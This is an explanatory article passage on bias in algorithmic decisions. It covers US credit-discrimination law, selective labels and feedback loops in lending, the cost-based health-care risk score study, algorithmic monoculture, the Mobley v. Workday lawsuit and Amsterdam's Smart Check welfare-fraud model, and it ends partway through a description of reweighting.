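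For decades, federal regulators applied this test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. Under their official interpretation, a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". A CFPB rule ended disparate-impact liability under the Act, effective 21 July 2026. Disparate treatment remains illegal, including deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race.

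The main argument for the rule is based on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law. Supporters also argue that the threat of liability pushes lenders to manage their results by race, which is itself a form of discrimination.

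Opponents reply that Congress meant the Act to cover effects, as committee reports from the 1970s indicate and the regulation long stated. They also point out that intent is hard to prove, especially with a model. The college default rate could harm Black applicants even if nobody at Earnest wanted it to. A test of intent alone also gives a lender less reason to look for a fairer model, since an unintended gap no longer puts the lender at risk under the Act.

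Lawsuits against the rule are pending. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so a judge could decide that the Act does cover disparate impact. Even then, the Act protects lenders that relied on the rule in good faith while it was in force.

The Fair Housing Act separately covers home loans. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overturn that ruling by changing its regulations. A mortgage lender that used a language model like those in the two experiments could therefore still face such a claim. The Act generally doesn't cover student loans or unsecured personal loans, which make up Earnest's business and much of Upstart's.

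For those loans, state law now matters more. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that prohibit disparate impact in lending, among other areas. Massachusetts based its case against Earnest on a state law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It argued partly that Earnest had broken that law by violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would be harder to argue about a disparate impact that occurred after July 2026. But it also argued that using the college default rate was unfair in itself, and that argument doesn't depend on the federal Act.

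Earnest's settlement remains in force despite the federal rule. It requires the company to test its models every year and, after its first compliance report, to send the state annual reports for three more years.

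## A lender that never sees how declined applicants would have repaid

Every lender lacks repayment records for the people it refuses, as Earnest did for applicants without a green card. This problem, known as selective labels, can keep a mistake going for years, even if nobody is prejudiced and every record is correct.

### Refused because of four bad loans

Suppose Larkfield lends to people in an occupation if past borrowers in that occupation have repaid at least 85% of their loans. Teachers and taxi drivers both repay 90% of their loans, but Larkfield doesn't know this. It has made 500 loans to teachers and only 20 to taxi drivers.

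The taxi drivers pass if they repaid at least 17 of their 20 loans. The chance that they fail, with four or more defaults, is one minus the chances of zero, one, two and three defaults:

1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) = 0.133

So there is a 13% chance that Larkfield refuses all taxi drivers because of bad luck. With 100 past loans the chance would be 4%, and for the teachers, who have 500, it is about 0.02%.

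Suppose four of Larkfield's 20 loans to taxi drivers default, which puts their repayment rate at 80%. Larkfield stops lending to taxi drivers. A year later it has hundreds of new loans to teachers, but its evidence on taxi drivers is still the same 20 loans, and it refuses taxi drivers again.

Larkfield can correct the opposite mistake, because it sees whether the people it lends to repay. If plumbers repay only 75% of the time, there is a 23% chance that they repay 17 or more of their first 20 loans, and Larkfield then keeps lending to them. If they repaid exactly 17, there is only about a 1% chance that their overall rate is still 85% or higher after 100 more loans.

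Over time, Larkfield corrects most of its wrong approvals but keeps its wrong refusals. Its records look excellent because borrowers in every occupation it still lends to repay well. Checking the figures more often hurts small groups. If Larkfield reviewed them after every loan, one more default would take a group from 17 of 20 repaid to 17 of 21, or 81%, and Larkfield would permanently stop lending to that group.

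Real credit models combine many inputs, so they rarely reject everyone in an occupation. But if a model almost never approves a certain kind of applicant, the lender learns little about how those applicants would have repaid, as with the taxi drivers.

### Thin credit files

A thin credit file shows few loans or a short history, so lenders have little evidence about the person. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this matters in the US mortgage market. They used credit reports on 50 million anonymous consumers, linked to property records and to marketing data from which they could estimate race and ethnicity.

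Lenders see repayment only for the applicants they approve, a problem called selective labels. One mortgage study got around this by checking whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the following two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other debt. Falling behind on another debt is only a proxy for mortgage default, but the two were closely related among approved applicants.

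VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was worse at telling good risks from bad ones among minority and low-income applicants. Its AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. For the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes it was 0.787, compared with 0.868 for the rest.

One possible reason is that a single formula, which is not allowed to use race, fits the majority better. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training a separate model for each group and by giving the groups equal weight in training, but neither change made much difference.

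The contents of the files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, a single late payment many years ago can do outsized damage to the score of someone with a thin file.

Thin files, past defaults and a narrow mix of loans explained about half of the accuracy gap. The other half was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that these applicants' incomes are less stable, in which case better credit files would not help much.

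A noisy score can lead to fewer approvals, even though noise can also raise people's scores, because a sensible lender gives less weight to weak evidence and more to the average. Suppose Larkfield requires a 90% chance of repayment, and its average applicant has an 88% chance. Judged on her file alone, Ruth has a 96% chance. If the file is thick enough to deserve half the weight, Larkfield's estimate is 92% and she gets the loan. If it is thin and deserves only a fifth, the estimate is 89.6% and she doesn't. Where the average applicant is above the cut-off, noise leads to more approvals.

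To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson built a mathematical model of mortgage lending. They needed to know how risky applicants just below the cut-off were, so they used loans made in the months before regulators' periodic examinations of banks' lending in poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more freely in those months, and the extra loans show how borderline applicants repay.

In the model, giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half the approval gap. Nearly half the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would also have approved. For low-income applicants, the rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also revealed bad risks that lenders had been approving. This figure is less reliable because the examinations had a weaker effect on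 lending to low-income applicants. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has shown how to make the scores equally precise in practice.

Applicants refused for having little credit history also can't build a repayment record without a loan, so the next lender has as little to go on as the last one.

### When a biased lender's data favour the people it disliked

Nobody in these examples was prejudiced. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proved that prejudice can make the resulting model better, not worse, for the people the prejudice targets, depending on what the developers train the model to predict.

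Suppose Larkfield's loan officers interview everyone and form accurate impressions, but don't record them. Teachers and taxi drivers fill in identical forms. In each group, a third make a good impression, a third an average one and a third a poor one. The officers dislike taxi drivers and approve only those who make a good impression.

| Impression at interview | Real repayment rate | Teachers | Taxi drivers |
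|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 96% | Approved | Approved |
| Average | 90% | Approved | Declined |
| Poor | 84% | Declined | Declined |

The developers have the forms, the decisions and the outcomes, but not the impressions. They could train a model on any of three targets:

| What the model predicts | Teachers | Taxi drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the officer approved the applicant | 67% | 33% |
| Whether an approved borrower repaid | 93% | 96% |
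| Whether the applicant was approved and repaid | 62% | 32% |

A model trained on the officers' decisions copies their bias, which is the risk in what Massachusetts accused Earnest of doing. A model that counts everyone the officers declined as a defaulter also copies it. But a model trained only on approved borrowers' outcomes rates taxi drivers above teachers, because the only drivers in its data are those strong enough to be approved despite the officers' bias. This effect grows as the officers get harsher on drivers. Rambachan and Roth call it "bias reversal".

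The proof requires that outcomes exist only for the people selected, that the officers hold one group to a stricter standard, and that the officers use relevant information missing from the data. Without the interviews, approved drivers would be no more likely to repay than declined drivers who gave the same answers on their forms, and the effect would disappear.

The proof also assumes that bias doesn't affect the outcomes themselves. That was false in the district where Larkfield's officers overcharged people, because the extra interest caused some of the defaults. The proof ignores chance too, which can easily outweigh the effect when a group has only 20 loans. Finally, it requires the model to have information on who belongs to which group. Lenders are allowed to use occupation but not race, and if the other inputs only partly reveal race, the effect can go either way.

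Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York, deleting some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained on whether police searched someone placed more of them there.

If Larkfield drops the interviews and relies on the model, it will expect 4% of taxi drivers to default, but 10% will, because taxi drivers as a whole repay 90% of the time. Its staff could easily mistake the higher default rate for concept drift, although the drivers have not changed.

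### The subprime trap

A bank can also refuse a group that it knows is profitable on average. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) describes how this could happen when a bank limits its risk of a large loss.

Their model has a mainstream bank, a subprime bank that charges more, and two groups of borrowers who are equally profitable on average. Each bank has a value-at-risk limit, which caps the chance of losing more than a set amount. If the profit from lending to a group follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a loss beyond the limit ρ is:

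Φ((ρ − μ) / σ)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Suppose a bank expects to make $5 million from lending to a group and will accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than $10 million. If the real standard deviation is $8 million, the chance is 3% and the bank should lend. But if the bank wrongly believes the standard deviation is $12 million, it calculates a chance of 10.6% and refuses.

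The subprime bank's higher interest gives it more protection against losses, so it lends to the group and sees the repayments. The mainstream bank never sees those repayments, so it never corrects its estimate. The borrowers keep paying subprime rates although they deserve better ones.

The proposed remedy is a temporary subsidy or partial guarantee, just large enough to bring the mainstream bank within its limit. In the example, that is about $4.7 million. As repayments come in, the bank's estimate falls, and the subsidy ends once the estimate is below about $9.1 million. Competition then forces the subprime bank to drop its extra charge.

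The subsidy would probably cost more in practice than it does in the model. The formula for updating the bank's estimate gives its initial belief no more weight than a single round of lending. In the example, the subsidy would end after one round regardless of how the borrowers repaid, but a real bank would want more evidence. If the group turned out to be as risky as the bank feared, the subsidy would have no natural end.

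Bouyamourn and Tolbert present a theoretical model without data. It assumes that only the bank that made a loan learns whether it was repaid, which is doubtful because real lenders share many of their records through credit reporting companies. A mainstream bank could therefore learn from a subprime lender's loans. The trap is more plausible for people who borrow from payday lenders and other lenders that don't report to the main companies.

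### Five feedback loops, and a comparison with policing

Lending decisions affect later data in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Feedback loop | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | People who expect a refusal stop applying | Some groups are missing from the data |
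| Individual | A refusal leaves someone less able to repay later | Real inequality between groups |
| Feature | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Inputs that misjudge some people |
| Outcome | A high interest rate causes a default | Outcomes that misjudge some people |
| ML model | Only approved applicants' outcomes enter the training data | Some groups are missing from the data |

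The taxi drivers are in an ML model loop, while the overcharged district and the hospital whose sepsis alerts changed which patients fell ill had outcome loops. The two kinds of loop need different remedies. Lending to some taxi drivers would produce the missing repayment data, but making more loans in the district at the inflated rate would only add to the misleading defaults.

Feedback loops can interact, and people can exploit them, for instance by opening several credit lines to raise a score. Loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that at first underestimated one group's interest in a video. Each recommendation produced new data on what people clicked, and the error eventually disappeared.

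Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, has a loop like the taxi drivers' but with a different result. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with two areas and one officer. Each day, the officer's chance of going to an area equals that area's share of the recorded crimes. Any crime the officer discovers there goes into the records.

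If both areas have the same crime rate, the system never detects this. When each starts with one recorded crime, the long-run share of patrols sent to either area is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If an officer's chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols. A refused group's record at Larkfield doesn't change, but the favoured area's record in the town keeps growing and seems to justify each new patrol.

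Residents' crime reports help correct the imbalance because they enter the records wherever the officer is. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the quieter area should get 48% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if residents' reports and crimes discovered by officers have equal weight, but only 38% if the reports have a tenth of the weight. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing which records go into the system can stop the loop. Their model town is much simpler than a real one, and they assume that officers and residents record crime accurately.

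### Guessing how declined applicants would have repaid

The cheapest remedy for a lender is reject inference, which means estimating how declined applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. Researchers have usually tested it on approved borrowers, which can't show whether the estimates are right. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had a better test because Monedo, an online lender of very small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the people Monedo had approved in the usual way.

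The researchers trained models on about 39,600 ordinary approvals, used 18,000 rejections in different ways, and tested the models on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
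| Let a model trained on approvals label each one | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected cases, in several rounds | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method, in the last row, leaves out the rejected applicants who are most and least like approved ones. A simple model then labels the cases it is surest about, marking more of them bad than good, and a more powerful model trains on the result. This prevented about two bad loans in every hundred. Five of the nine methods in the full comparison did worse overall than ignoring rejected applicants.

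These modest results make sense because the guesses come from a model that has learned only from approved borrowers. If Larkfield used its 20 loans to infer how the refused taxi drivers would have repaid, it would get 80% again and become more certain of it. Reject inference works best when a lender has decided only on recorded inputs, as Monedo's automated system did. When loan officers also use their own impressions, approved and declined applicants with identical forms can differ in how likely they are to repay. In the interview example, the approved taxi drivers repaid 96% of the time, but the declined ones would have done so 87% of the time.

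Kozodoi and colleagues got more benefit from changing how they tested models. Approved borrowers are an easier group, so testing only on them gives results that are too optimistic. In one simulation, such a test predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad, and 21% did. The researchers' alternative also includes rejected applicants, assigning each a random outcome based on an existing estimate of their risk and averaging the results over many repetitions. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. They estimate that a lender using the method to decide how many people to approve could earn about 8% more. The method doesn't need perfect risk estimates, but it can't reveal that a whole group is less risky than the lender believes.

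### Approving a few applicants at random

A lender can observe the missing outcomes directly through exploratory lending, which means approving some people it would normally decline. For the taxi drivers, 80 more loans would give about a 90% chance of raising their overall repayment rate to 85%. If they really repay 90% of the time, about eight of the 80 would default. If they repay only 75% of the time, about 20 would default, and Larkfield would have lost money confirming that it was right to decline them.

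It would also take a long time. If 20 taxi drivers apply each month and Larkfield approves one in ten, it needs 40 months to make the loans and another two years to see whether the last ones are repaid.

Random approvals can be expensive in a risky market. Monedo's experiment produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Those extra bad loans could cost up to about $230,000, assuming the average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33% that Kozodoi and colleagues use in their profit estimates. Borrowers can be harmed too, because someone who defaults on an experimental loan may find it harder to borrow again.

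A lender can reduce the cost by making smaller loans or approving only people just below its cut-off. The second option resembles the extra lending before bank examinations that Blattner and Nelson used. Their borderline borrowers defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in the same group, a much smaller gap than at Monedo. But the lender learns nothing from these loans about people far below the cut-off, who may include a group that its model badly misjudges.

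### Adding cash-flow data

The third remedy is to learn more about each applicant. Bank statements show income, rent and spending even for someone who has never borrowed. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which account or payment records improved predictions of default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that such data might reduce the part of the accuracy gap that credit files don't explain, but they didn't test this. They did try adding payday loan records, which didn't reduce the gap, so more data doesn't always help.

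More detailed data can also create unfairness that simple checks miss. Kim and colleagues studied more than 100,000 very small loans in Spain, with data that included bank transactions and details of applicants' devices. Models that seemed fair when the researchers checked one characteristic at a time could be less fair to people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as gender, age and number of children. Checking every combination is difficult because the groups soon become as small as Larkfield's 20 taxi drivers.

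A lender that uses cash-flow data still doesn't know how the applicants it declined would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model that scores small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements. Its developers trained it on approved applicants, then used it to score 264 rejected ones. It rated none of them low-risk, and the developers concluded that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But the result shows only that the model agreed with the lender, because nobody knows how those businesses would have repaid.

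Larkfield could combine the two approaches by asking declined taxi drivers for bank statements and lending to those whose accounts look healthy. It would probably lose less than with random approvals, and it would see whether these drivers repaid. But it would learn only about drivers with healthy accounts, and it couldn't assume that the others would repay equally well.

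## A health-care score that used past spending to stand for medical need

A developer that has outcome data for everyone, unlike a lender, can still train a model to predict the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this problem in a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but hospitals used it to judge how much care the patient needed.

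The extra care came from programmes that give people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Sicker patients with the same score

The researchers studied one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured. The algorithm scored each patient every year from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked the doctors of everyone else in the top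 45% to consider enrolling them.

The researchers measured how sick the patients were by linking the scores to medical records and counting each person's active chronic conditions. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Using earlier research, the team calculated that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

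The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The share of Black patients among automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score would probably increase the share by less, because the simulation used patients' recorded health in the year that the score was meant to predict.

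Doctors had a chance to correct the score but hardly changed the result. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

### Right about cost and wrong about need

The score did what its developer had trained it to do. Patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, whatever their race:

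E(cost given score, Black) ≈ E(cost given score, white)

Here E means the average. In the top 5% of scores, for example, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the same comparison fails for illness:

E(conditions given score, Black) > E(conditions given score, white)

Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely causes from earlier research, including poor transport, difficulty getting time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices.

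Suppose Carol and Diane each have four chronic conditions. Carol lives near a hospital and sees a specialist whenever she needs one, so each of her conditions leads to $3,000 of care a year. Diane can't easily leave work for appointments, so each of her conditions leads to $2,400. The hospital selects anyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more.

| | Carol | Diane | Diane, if she had a fifth condition |
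|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $9,600 | $12,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $9,600 | $12,000 |
| Selected for extra care | Yes | No | Yes |

Every cost prediction is exactly right, yet Diane has to become sicker than Carol to get the same help. This can happen without race as an input, because the inputs include Diane's low spending last year. Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't help her, but a model that predicted the number of conditions would treat the two women equally.

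### What an auditor has to compare

An auditor who saw only the scores might have concluded that they slightly favoured Black patients, whose average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. Black patients made up 12% of the yearly records but 17.7% of automatic selections, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. The adverse impact ratio would have shown no disadvantage, because it doesn't account for Black patients at this hospital being sicker on average and so needing the programme more often.

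Adding the cost records would not have revealed the bias, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The auditor also required a measure of medical need not based on spending. Outsiders can rarely get both the scores and such a measure, because vendors usually keep their algorithms and data secret.

Medical records are not a perfect measure of need either. A doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a chronic condition or order a blood test. If Black patients were more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the real gap was larger than the one the researchers found.

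### Changing what the model predicts

To test other targets, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
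| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Having the score predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. Predicting avoidable cost is a reasonable compromise, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

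After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patient records. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training method but changed its target to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

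That figure comes from existing records, and a fix that works on past data can still fail in live use, as one did in Amsterdam. The developer planned to include the improvement in a later version. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, says the researchers also offered other organisations free help with their algorithms.

Later work has made the problem easier to look for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has reviewers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which compares possible targets using a small sample. Its developers report that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. A hospital could run such a check before building a model, but only on targets it already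 records.

The choice of inputs matters too, which is the subject of *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. For example, adding the distance from a patient's home to the nearest hospital can improve predictions of cost while making the score a worse guide to need, because people who live far away may get less care without being any healthier. The bias checklist gives a similar example, a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to stroke, but both are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

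It is unclear how many products still use cost as their target. Cost was the industry's usual choice in 2019, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The 2024 study of inputs still describes such algorithms as often designed to predict spending.

### The same mistake at every client

A vendor's score that underestimates some patients' needs does so at every hospital that buys it, whereas a nurse who makes the same mistake affects one caseload, and those patients may do better with another nurse. Researchers call many institutions' reliance on the same model or data "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen résumés, as do eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Organisations share systems partly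 because few can afford to build their own.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 30%. Each employer's error rate is 30% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that shutting a person out of many jobs in this way is unfair even when the model is accurate overall.

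Sharing a model can also lead to worse decisions overall, even if the model is better than what each employer used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen without any sudden change in conditions. As a rough illustration, suppose two employers replace recruiters who wrongly reject 40% of strong candidates with the same software, which wrongly rejects 30%. If the recruiters' mistakes were independent, both employers used to reject the same strong candidate 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With the shared software, both reject the candidate 30% of the time.

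This calculation makes the recruiters look better than it should, because people's mistakes aren't independent either. If recruiters at both firms disliked the same accent, they would reject many of the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick analogy with agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. A shared model is also easier to repair. One change of target could improve the health score for every client, while retraining thousands of doctors would take much longer.

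*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) used standard fairness datasets to measure how often different models fail the same people. Models that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) and depended on the method of adaptation. The experiments used test data, so they don't show how often real employers or hospitals turn away the same people.

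### Mobley v. Workday

It isn't obvious who should be held responsible for a vendor's mistake. The employer didn't build the model, and the vendor can argue that it didn't hire or reject anyone. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, may help settle this for hiring. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, and some of its features compare applications with a job's requirements.

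Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him, even though he was qualified. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He argues that Workday trained its software on biased data and that the software puts Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

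Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A tool that leaves out protected traits can still have a disparate impact, as the health score did without using race.

The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

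Lin explained her reasoning with a hypothetical case. Suppose a vendor deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

At that stage, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. This is where the main points stood in early December 2026:

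| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Did Workday's software reject Mobley, and does it disadvantage Black, older or disabled applicants? | Allegation, which Workday denies |
| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Ruling of July 2024: yes, if it performs part of the hiring |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Ruling of July 2024: claim dismissed, because Mobley did not adequately allege that Workday finds candidates for employers |
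| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Ruling of July 2024: claim dismissed for lack of supporting facts, but Mobley can ask to restore it if evidence appears |
| Can applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together? | Preliminary ruling of May 2025: yes, but Workday has asked the judge to reverse it |
| Can California law apply to applicants and jobs in other states? | Ruling of June 2026: yes, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters |
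| Does the software penalise signs of disability, such as gaps in employment? | Allegation, which the judge allowed to proceed in June 2026 |

People who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 can join the age claim by opting in, according to Holland & Knight (2025). More than 15,000 have done so, but the potential group is far larger. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that, by Workday's own figures, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system during the period. Some of those rejections may not have involved Workday's AI features, because employers can use the platform without them. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for the preliminary ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

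On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, errors may vary more between employers than if they all used the same score. In July 2025, Lin had postponed a similar dispute over HiredScore, a product Workday acquired, until she considered whether to break up the group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

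Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people join a lawsuit like this when employers have rejected them. We would therefore expect rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software is biased. Comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it turned on a feature would be more useful.

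Such a comparison needs the applicants' ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case don't include them. It says the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and also declined to say whether the software caused the rejections. Even with ages, the expert would need a measure of qualifications that doesn't come from past hiring decisions, just as the hospital study needed a measure of illness that didn't come from spending. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

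## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

The people suing Workday still lack the data they need to test its software for age bias. Amsterdam gave outsiders much better access to Smart Check, a model it built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city immediately handed over the code and documents the journalists requested in January 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Few independent evaluations exist of AI systems that public bodies have deployed, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

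Amsterdam had reason to be careful because Dutch officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal involved a risk-profiling algorithm and brought down the national government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article, describes how the city began designing its fraud-detection model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because recipients must repay any overpayment.

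### From past investigations to a risk score

In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label was a proxy, and the city admitted that its staff interpreted it subjectively. The labels were also selective, because Amsterdam knew the outcomes only for people somebody had suspected, whereas a lender knows them only for applicants it approved. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare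 recipients.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets, income, housing situation and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, which works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them together, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Being able to see each input's contribution doesn't rule out bias, because each one can look reasonable even if the inputs together give one group higher scores.

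### The first bias test

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared the share of each group's applicants that the model had wrongly flagged.

People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be in this position. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Leaving out nationality and gender had not made the results equal.

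The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In the usual version of this method, each combination of group and outcome gets the following weight:

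weight = (size of the group × overall share of cases with that outcome) / actual number of cases in the combination

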